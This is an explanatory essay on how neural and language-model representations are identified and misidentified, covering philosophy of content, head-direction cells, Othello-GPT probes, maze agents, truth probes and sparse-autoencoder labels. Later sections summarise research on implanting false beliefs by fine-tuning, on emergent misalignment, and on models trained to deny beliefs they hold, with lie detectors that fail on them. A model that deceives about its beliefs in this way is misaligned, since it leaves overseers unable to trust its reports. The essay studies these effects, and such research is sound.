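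Fodor replied that the same problem arises during the lessons. If an aeroplane had flown past then, it would also have set off the state, so the child learned to respond to "bird or aeroplane". A teacher would have corrected the child, but appealing to that correction explains the content of the child's state by what the teacher intended, and the theory was supposed to explain intentions too.

Head-direction cells may avoid this problem, because landmarks correct the bump without anyone intending it. If the bump had drifted while the brain was learning the room, it would have moved back when the mouse saw a familiar landmark. But this correction aligns the bump with the landmark, so it might only show that the cells represent direction relative to the landmark.

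### Function, users and success

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looked instead at the mechanisms that use a signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) introduces the idea with language, where it is natural to think that sentences get their meaning from how speakers understand them. Millikan applied a similar idea to biology. A *producer* makes the signal and a *consumer* responds to it, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. The signal represents whatever had to be true for the consumer's past responses to succeed in the usual way.

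Some marine bacteria provide a good test because they contain a real compass, made of magnetic particles that line them up with the earth's field. Feser (2010) recounts that Dretske discussed them after turning to biological functions to explain error. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim away from the surface, where oxygen would harm them. A bar magnet can turn them round and send them up. Do the particles then correctly represent the local field, or misrepresent the direction of safe water?

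Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that align with the local magnetic field. In any experiment we could run, the field would predict the particles' alignment better than the direction of low-oxygen water would. Oxygen doesn't influence the alignment, according to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*. But swimming in the direction of alignment helped the bacteria's ancestors only when it took them to water with little oxygen. On Millikan's account, the particles therefore represent the direction of such water, not the field that best predicts their alignment, and they misrepresent that direction when a magnet is nearby.

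Critics doubt that evolutionary history can always determine exactly what a signal represents. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing will also snap at lead pellets. If there were no pellets while frogs were evolving, natural selection couldn't have distinguished a signal for "food" from a signal for "food or pellet". Millikan answers that only the food explains how snapping kept frogs alive. This answer works only if the explanation of past success determines what a signal represents, which the critics question.

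Shea combines parts of both approaches. In Shea's account, an internal state represents something in the world if the system can exploit a relation between the two, such as a correlation, and if that relation helps explain how the system performs a task. Natural selection, learning or a similar process must have stabilised the task. According to Harding in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Shea also requires the correlation to hold for a single reason, which excludes coincidences.

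This gives a direct answer to the disjunction problem. The match between the bump and the mouse's heading explains why the mouse reaches its nest. The bump matches "heading, or wherever drift has put the bump" more often, but the extra matches all occur when the bump would send the mouse the wrong way, so they don't explain how it ever reaches the nest.

### Two kinds of cell

On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, a drifted bump of activity in head-direction cells misrepresents heading if other circuits use the bump to steer, because they succeed when it matches the heading. Dretske's account gives the same answer if the cells developed to carry information about heading. But on his definition of information alone, the drifted bump carries no information about heading, so it can't misrepresent it.

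Fodor objected that if content is defined by normal circumstances, anything a system represents in those circumstances must be true. But a head-direction ring can build up errors in the dark even when every part is working properly, and darkness is normal for a nocturnal animal. Millikan can reply that "normal" conditions are the ones that explain past successes, however common they are.

The theories divide differently over the rotated stripe, where the mouse's brain works as it should but the experimenter has made the surroundings misleading. Millikan and Shea can call the result an error about heading in the room. Harding notes that some philosophers who tie content to the producer would usually deny that an uncooperative environment causes misrepresentation.

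It is harder to say what the cells that alternate between left and right represent. Their direction correlates with heading, so on Dretske's approach they could be noisy heading cells, unless they developed to carry something else. On Millikan's account, what they represent depends on the circuits that use their signal, which appear to include grid cells. If the resulting sweeps help the rat sample places on either side, a direction 20 degrees to the left is not an error. The signal may even be an instruction rather than a description, since Millikan allows both. If another circuit uses the same cells to find the rat's heading, their signal misrepresents it in almost every theta cycle.

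Shea's account requires us to find the task that the alternation helps with. Hippocampal sweeps point at the goal more consistently before correct choices. This is the right sort of evidence, but it doesn't show that the sweeps caused those choices.

### Criteria for language models

Harding turned the requirements of information, use and possible misrepresentation into tests for language models. The test for information uses a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between activations and a property. For example, if half the sentences in a set have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the singular-or-plural label has one bit of uncertainty. If a probe predicts that label with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label.

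To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change its activations so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep their predictions. If the model uses the property, its predictions should get worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "the man with the children". If it uses the subject's number, removing that information should make it give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. A switch to "was" would not be evidence that it uses number, even if it made the model's predictions worse.

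To test for misrepresentation, researchers would instead correct the representation and see whether performance improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could change the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more grammatical, misrepresenting "waltzes" explains the error. The equivalent test in a mouse would be to move a drifted bump back to the actual heading, change nothing else, and see whether the mouse navigates better.

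*Representation in large language models* objects that the correctness of a representation doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A mouse that represents its heading accurately can still go the wrong way because it has forgotten where its nest is. But Harding's test can distinguish this mouse from one that has its heading wrong, since correcting the represented heading would help only the second mouse.

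Harding accepts that the tests may not always give a single answer. If two properties are so closely linked that researchers can't change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state to count as something like a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

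- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers for rephrased, negated and combined sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone also leaves a disjunction problem, because researchers can only test it on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners". Coherence doesn't rule out all of these alternatives either. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly on practical grounds, because we couldn't use a representation that we had to find again for every subject.

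To interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we begin by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Ajabi and colleagues made a similar assumption about the mouse when they trained their decoder while the stripe was still. Training it this way makes later errors measurable, but it assumes that the cells represented heading in the first place.

### Is decoding evidence of representation?

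The philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the idea that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They argued in 2019 that the dictum is false, because a decoder can rely on patterns that the brain doesn't use. They suggested connecting decoding to behaviour, for instance by checking whether people take longer to classify stimuli that are harder for a decoder to classify.

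In the same year, the neuroscientist Romain Brette attacked the idea of neural codes more broadly. He argued that a tuning curve relates firing to a quantity the experimenter varied, under conditions the experimenter chose, and that those conditions can't be read from the firing itself. He also argued that such codes have no structure, so they can't represent relations between things.

The head-direction system is a fairly good counterexample to the claim about structure, because the ring preserves the order and rough spacing of headings. Shea counts this kind of correspondence as a relation that a system can exploit. Brette's point about conditions is harder to answer. The ring persists during sleep but no longer tracks the mouse's heading, so a tuning curve measured in a waking mouse is weak evidence of what the same activity represents in a sleeping one.

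A defender of decoding can also adopt a less demanding idea of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something just means carrying information about it, probes bear directly on whether a model represents the world. The defender must then explain how a representation can be wrong.

Learned features raise the same problem, because researchers judge a sparse autoencoder partly by how accurately it rebuilds a model's activations. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, so we could rebuild many words from a shared stock. But the columns would only reflect how the words were printed and would not be units of meaning. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder could rebuild activations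 accurately from features that have no meaning of their own, although Grindrod grants that many features are easy to interpret, which suggests that they do have meaning.

### What a predictive comparison can settle

On all of these accounts, a fair comparison on held-out units can show that the activity depends on more than the label captures. Comparing the decoded variable's departures from the label with outside quantities can also show what those departures depend on. If they follow the direction of food in sessions that the researchers didn't use to fit the model, the cells carry information about the food.

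Poor prediction doesn't always rule out a candidate for what a variable represents, though. Suppose an animal gives twenty alarm calls for every real hawk, and moving shadows predict the calls far better than hawks. Fleeing is useful only when there is a hawk, so on Millikan's account the call can still mean "hawk", in which case nineteen of the twenty calls are false.

To tell a wrong heading from a correct value of something else, researchers need to know how the rest of the brain uses the signal. They could rotate a landmark until the bump has moved by 90 degrees, then let the mouse run to a nest it can't see. They could also move the bump directly and leave the landmarks alone. If the mouse then ran off course by the same angle as the bump had moved, that would be strong evidence that its brain uses the bump as a heading and that the heading was wrong. If the mouse ran straight to the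 nest, the cells might represent something else, or the mouse might have found its way by other means.

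## Do AI models encode something other than the variable a probe was trained on?

Researchers can edit any activation in an AI model, whereas moving the bump of activity in a mouse's brain is difficult. If they also design the task, they know the label exactly, so measurement error, such as from a bad camera, can't explain a mismatch between the label and the decoded value. The model may still encode the wrong value of the labelled quantity, or encode a different quantity.

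Researchers usually compare candidate labels for an AI model by how well a probe can decode each one, whereas the mouse studies compared encoding models of the same cells. The two comparisons can give different results, because a probe may decode a label poorly even when the activations contain all the information about it.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games. The model saw only the names of squares, never a board or the rules. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.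 A copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), so the model wasn't simply repeating memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong more than 25% of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so its accuracy depended on what the model had learned. They concluded that the model encodes the board nonlinearly.

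In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a linear probe reads the board from Othello-GPT much more accurately when the labels are relative to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to that player. The probe was right 99.6% of the time with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with only 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

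A little algebra shows why. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ otherwise, and let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc's colour is then $c=mp$. If $m$ and $p$ are each positive half the time and independent of each other,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,m)=E[m^2p]=E[p]=0,$$

and the covariance of $c$ with $p$ is zero for the same reason. So if the activations hold $m$ and $p$ along separate directions, the best-fitting weighted sum of them carries no information about colour, although multiplying them gives the colour exactly. The accuracies fit this account. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right $53+47/2=76.5\%$ of the time. The linear colour probes scored 75% in one study and just under 80% in the other, so they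 had probably learned little beyond which squares were occupied.

Othello-GPT therefore encodes "mine" rather than "black", the variable Li and colleagues first chose, and the encoded value is nearly always correct. Either variable can be converted into the other if you know whose turn it is, so no measure of information could favour "mine" once the turn is included. "Mine" is still the better description because it is simpler to read from the model's activity and the model appears to compute it. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

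Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to change who owned a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' edits, which used the nonlinear colour probe, left an average of 0.12 errors. These edits show that the model uses its board representation to predict moves, but the similar results are not evidence for either label, ownership or colour, over the other.

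*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later found that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even in a one-layer Othello-GPT, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that the representation grows stronger in deeper models. But even the better label is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changes the predicted moves, so the model may have more than one way of finding them.

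### An ideal observer's beliefs

Othello-GPT can work out the whole board from the moves. In other tasks a model can only estimate how likely something is. Take a machine with two hidden states, A and B, that prints a digit at each step. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and between digits it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should give A a probability of 0.8. Since the machine may then switch, the probability drops to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. A second 1 raises it to

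$$\frac{0.74\times0.8}{0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2}\approx0.92.$$

This running set of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*. A probability of 0.92 for A is correct given the digits so far, even if the machine is actually in state B.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of machines like this one. One machine had three hidden states, so each belief state consisted of three probabilities that add up to 1 and could be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible belief states formed a fractal there. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations to the ideal observer's belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. This pattern emerged during training. With another machine, some different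 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. The activations still differed between those belief states, so the network stored more than its next prediction.

The network reads only the symbols, and the belief state contains everything they reveal about the hidden state. The belief state must therefore carry at least as much information about the activations as the hidden state does, even in an untrained network, much as the bump's position predicts firing at least as well as heading does. The evidence that the network encodes the belief state is instead that a linear map recovers it and that training produces the pattern.

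This also differs from the obvious label. A probe trained on the hidden state would often disagree with the true state, but the model wouldn't be at fault, because no observer could have done better from the same symbols. Some of the differences between the mouse's decoded and tracked headings could have the same explanation. With poor cues, even the best possible estimate of heading will sometimes be 30 degrees off.

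An approximation of the ideal observer's beliefs sometimes describes a model's activations better than the ideal beliefs do. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) point out that attention processes earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't update a belief one symbol at a time. They derived the approximate beliefs that attention can compute under this restriction, and these explained the geometry of the activations partway through the network.

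### Agents with an inaccurate map

A model that moves around is a closer parallel to the mouse, because researchers can compare its decoded belief with both the true state and its action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b text mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned in words and chose one of four moves.

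The researchers trained a nonlinear probe on the model's activations from just before it began reasoning. The probe predicted whether each cell of the maze held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. It was right for about 70% of cells, and on average it placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the true maze and on the decoded map, and checked whether the model's actual move was in each set.

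| Maze width | Move is best on the true maze | Move is best on the decoded map | Best only on the true maze | Best only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 9% | 2% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 19% | 12% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 14% | 13% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 13% | 13% |

The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the reported averages.

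The true maze predicted the moves better than the decoded map at every maze size, averaging 86.9% against 82.5%. When Arghal and colleagues grouped the mazes by wall density instead, the decoded map did better at only one of six densities, by about one percentage point. This is the opposite of the mouse result, where the decoded variable was the better predictor.

Arghal and colleagues put more weight on the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which they take as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of purpose. But this figure covers only moves that were already wrong in the true maze, much like the "moments of drift" in the mouse. It leaves out moves that were right only in the true maze. In the largest mazes, these were about as common as moves that were right only on the decoded map, and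 in the smallest, they were far more common. With four possible moves, and often two equally good ones, many mistakes will also be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

The true maze's better predictions don't show that the model acts on the true maze, because the probe may decode the model's map badly. Similarly, a variable decoded from too few neurons can predict activity worse than the label does, even when the neurons encode something other than the label. To allow for this, Arghal and colleagues also accepted moves that were best for any of the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions of the agent and goal. The decoded map then predicted the model's moves better than the true maze did. But including more positions makes more moves acceptable whatever the model represents, so a fair comparison would give the true maze the same allowance.

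The model may not depend on this map at all. The researchers copied in activations from mazes where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe reads had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they edited all layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Since the maze stays in the prompt, the model can presumably read it again and doesn't need an internal summary, whereas a mouse in the dark can't look at its surroundings again.

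### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in October 2026 in a 9 by 9 maze with a locked door and a key. They asked how well each action suited the decoded belief, which they expressed as a probability for every possible state. Let $q(s)$ be the decoded probability of state $s$, $V(s,a)$ the value of where action $a$ leads from there, and $a_t$ the action taken. The belief-action gap is

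$$R=\max_a\sum_s q(s)V(s,a)-\sum_s q(s)V(s,a_t).$$

Suppose the probe puts the agent in cell X with probability 0.7 and in cell Y with probability 0.3. Going left is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, and going up is worth 1 from X and 3 from Y. The expected value is 1.4 for going left and 1.6 for going up, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.2.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the decoded belief became vaguer. On states not used to train it, the probe located the agent exactly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

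Some of the fall may come from how the gap is calculated. When a belief is vague, each action's value is an average over many cells, which tends to bring the values closer together and shrink the gap, whatever the agent does. Consistent with this, the gap before reasoning was 0.514 in cases where every probe was right and the beliefs were sharp, but 0.316 on the unfamiliar states, where the beliefs were much vaguer.

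The values are also uncertain. Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the model's own choices. On new states, these values predicted the model's action 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap could therefore mean that the inferred values are wrong.

The main analyses don't test whether the decoded belief predicts the action better than the true state does. That comparison would parallel the mouse result, and the researchers could make it because they know the true state at every step.

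Some of their other results suggest that wrong beliefs aren't the main cause of bad moves. They interrupted the model during its reasoning, asked it six questions about its surroundings, and recorded which move it currently preferred. The preferred move changed in 682 cases, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of them. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. But the model answered these questions in separate runs, so it may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

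*Seeing Isn't Believing* provides a better example of a wrong value. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent might see a knife on a table and keep searching for a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases where an agent ignored what it had just seen. They measured the agent's belief by asking it a yes-or-no question and comparing the scores it gave the two answers. The agents typically formed a strong wrong belief after acting, and the contrary observation changed it only slightly. When the researchers added a description of the true state to an agent's history, its belief became correct and it succeeded more often.

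This resembles a drifted bump that a landmark fails to correct. But Wang and colleagues chose cases where the agent had ignored the true state, so that state was bound to predict its next action badly. The correction is more informative because it shows that agents given the right state could often complete the task, though it may also have helped just by repeating a fact that the agent had overlooked.

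### Truth probes and implanted facts

A *truth probe* learns to separate true from false statements by the activations they produce in a model. Researchers then use it to estimate what the model treats as true. Although the training statements are labeled by whether they are true, the probe may respond to something that usually accompanies truth, such as familiar wording.

Negation helps separate truth from familiarity. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same familiar pair of names, but only one is true. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model, but beat chance on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors,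 but the result suggests that whether "true" is a good name for the direction depends on the model.

Researchers can deliberately make a model's own estimate wrong by fine-tuning it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 40,000 artificial documents that presented a false claim as true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then applied a truth probe they had trained on unrelated general knowledge. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except when the implanted claim was blatantly wrong, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

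If the probe follows the model's estimate of truth, this is a wrong value of the labelled quantity. The model's behaviour supports that interpretation. It used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it usually defended implanted claims against objections. But the probe gave a similar result when the researchers only put a persuasive false claim in the prompt, and the model often gave up that claim when challenged. A truth probe can therefore give similar results whether the model's commitment to a claim is firm or very weak.

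Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to separate the false facts from the rest, testing each fact with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes identified most of the false facts, but failed to identify all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff. Slocum and colleagues warn that identifying a false fact this way doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. One of their probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

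### Playing a role

A model playing a role may assert things it does not treat as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested them on claims that the figure would have believed but that are false today. They scaled their truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

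Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, although the model played the part convincingly. When challenged, it defended the claims 14% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised the score by 0.124, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This raised the score of statements that denied atrocities or endorsed the people responsible by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements it was tested on.

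In the role-playing result, the model's output seems to misrepresent its estimate, which does not change. That is the least surprising explanation, but Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The historical claims give some reason to worry about this. They scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which implies about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average false statement. The model may be less sure that these claims are false, or the probe may be responding to how plausible they sound. The probe does predict behaviour somewhat. Role-playing models defended about 7% of statements whose scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

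The problem is harder for lie detectors, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. A model fine-tuned to deny something is lying only if it still believes it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *"Did you lie?"*, surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has no such belief, its statement was mislabeled as a lie, and a probe that detects no lie is correct.

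To get better labels, the researchers trained 13 models that revealed a belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. One of these models used feminine French grammar because it took the user to be a woman, but said it didn't know the user's gender when asked. Detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had a typical balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models simply prompted to lie, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. So unreliable labels can't be the only reason lie detectors fail. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by selecting models whose beliefs were legible in that reasoning.

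### Hidden knowledge behind a bad threshold

Researchers often compare a probe's output with the model's answer. If the probe is right where the answer is wrong, they may conclude that the model encodes information that its answer doesn't reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found a simpler explanation for most of the difference between the two.

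Researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. It did in half of them, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures it hadn't been trained on, had an AUC of 0.964. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one.

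Before a model answers, it assigns a score to each possible word. Villuri and colleagues used no probe, but subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". This difference, the *margin*, was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. But it was positive for every problem, so the model always favored "yes". On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold of zero. Moving the threshold using a single number fitted to other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins so that about half were negative.

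In this case, the model's answer is a poor measurement of its estimate, because the answer can stay "yes" while the estimate varies. Most of the hidden knowledge was already in the output scores, and the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Some of the advantage remains, so the threshold doesn't explain everything.

The probe also picked up more than logical validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, evidently because many of the invalid ones sounded less plausible. For invalid conclusions that rearranged the words of the valid one, the AUC was only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. The model therefore does seem to compute something about validity, but the overall score also reflects plausibility.

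They also showed how poor labels can create an apparent signal. When models wrote their own conclusions and the researchers marked these by matching keywords, probes seemed to predict which ones were correct, but they had partly learned quirks of the marking scheme. Ten visible properties of the answers, such as length and format, predicted the marks slightly better than the probes did, with an AUC of 0.870 against 0.856. Stricter marking cut the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

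### Leakage in concept scores

Designers can also build the labels into a model from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described networks with two parts. The first part takes an image and predicts a score for each named concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second uses only those scores to predict the answer, such as the bird's species. The designers hope people can then explain each answer by its concepts.

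A model's score for a concept can also contain information about other things. Suppose a model must distinguish cardinals from red-headed woodpeckers, and the only concept is "has a red head". The true label is 1 for both birds, so using it to tell them apart is no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. But suppose the first part of the model gives cardinals a score of 0.95 and woodpeckers 0.85. Both scores are good estimates of the concept, but a threshold at 0.9 separates the species perfectly, so the predicted concept predicts the species better than the true concept does.

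Researchers call this *concept leakage*. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then used its scores on the other digits to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Both labels are "no" for all of those digits, so the labels carry no information, but the scores still predicted this better than chance. The scores reflect how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, and a 3, for example, resembles a 5 more than a 0 does.

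Training both parts together can encourage leakage, because the network minimises the sum of two errors, one for the concepts and one for the final answer. If a slight shift in a concept score raises the first error a little but reduces the second a lot, training will favour the shift.

Leakage has the same structure as a shared fluctuation in neural recordings. Each score is the concept plus something extra, here the species, and the same extra information can enter many scores at once. If we predicted one concept's score from all the others, they could predict it better than that concept's true label does, even with the predicted score held out. In the brain, the extra part might be arousal, which has no bearing on heading, whereas leaked information is often what the task needs. A learned feature that is labeled only after training could also carry extra information, but we would have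 no true concept score to compare it with.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the bird example, but it also discards the network's legitimate uncertainty about blurred images. Correcting a single score is a more revealing check. If we replace the woodpecker's 0.85 with the true value of 1, the score crosses the threshold and the model classifies the bird as a cardinal. In Harding's test for misrepresentation, correcting a wrong value should improve the model's performance. Here the correction makes it worse, because the second part of the model was using the score to tell the species apart.

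## How well do labels predict when learned features are active?

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its labels before training, whereas a language model usually labels the features of a sparse autoencoder after training. Such an *automatic label* predicts when a feature will be active. For example, a feature labelled "diseases" should be active on text about diseases and inactive on other text.

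Checking whether a label predicts when a feature is active is like comparing the mouse's decoded angle with the heading tracked by the camera. The feature's activation corresponds to the decoded angle and the label to the tracked heading, except that a verbal label usually has no measured value. In most studies, a second language model judges whether a passage fits the label, so an apparent mismatch may be that model's error. A few researchers avoid this problem by testing labels that ordinary code can check, such as a word's first letter.

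### Writing and scoring an automatic label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the usual procedure to label features and score the labels. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active and prompted it for a label, a short description of what the passages had in common, such as "sentiment terms". They then tested the label on 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that didn't. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini was given the label and predicted whether the feature was active on each passage. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so 0.5 is chance.

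This is called *detection scoring*. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used two other scores. For the first, the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activated the feature. The second uses no judge and measures whether the label is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't.

A label can get a high detection score and still usually be wrong in ordinary text, because random passages rarely come close to fitting a label. Suppose a label fits every passage that activates the feature and 2% of all other passages. It scores $(1+0.98)/2=0.99$. If the feature is active in only one passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 passages, the label fits the 100 that activate the feature and 1,998 that don't. The feature is therefore inactive in about 95% of the passages that fit the label.

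A label written from a feature's strongest activating passages may describe only those passages. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* reports a small test on 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote each label from the five strongest passages, and another model tried to recognise the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth from the label. Its average score was close to chance. One label mentioned Redbubble, a website that sells custom prints. The three strongest passages were about Redbubble, but the fourth seemed to come from a honey shop, the seventh was a software release note and the eighth described an Indian bandit.

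Passages ranked sixth are still near the top, so a fault in the scoring may partly explain scores this low. Korznikov and colleagues' labels averaged 0.90 on passages of varying activation strength. Still, the Redbubble label would have looked excellent to anyone who read only the first three examples. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues wrote one of their sets of labels using five passages from each of four bands of activation strength.

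Many researchers look up feature labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory, instead of writing their own. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that these labels varied substantially in reliability. They trained versions of Gemma 3 27B to name a feature from its direction alone, without example passages, and compared the results with Neuronpedia labels that had passed a strict filter. With the same amount of training, the two labels agreed for about half of the features in layer 16 and a quarter of those in layer 53. Meng and colleagues don't treat either label as ground truth, so we can't tell which was wrong when they disagreed.

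Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label. They call it weak if it consists only of selected passages that activate the feature, and moderate if the label predicts activity on new passages. For stronger evidence, they want the test passages to include near misses and the label to distinguish the feature from similar ones.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) found a way to test labels about meaning without asking a judge what each passage means. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. A feature that follows meaning should therefore respond the same way to both versions of a sentence.

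Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian, and added paraphrases checked by native speakers. The model was again Gemma 3 27B, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features for each layer. A feature counted as active if its activation was above zero at the sentence's last token (a word or piece of a word).

Many features followed meaning across languages. Karne measured overlap as the number of features active on both sentences divided by the number active on either. The average overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. Two sentences with 16 active features each would have an overlap of $9/23=0.39$ if they shared nine. The overlap between the two Serbian alphabets was 0.73.

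To test labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and had a Neuronpedia label that described a meaning. The *miss rate* is how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.
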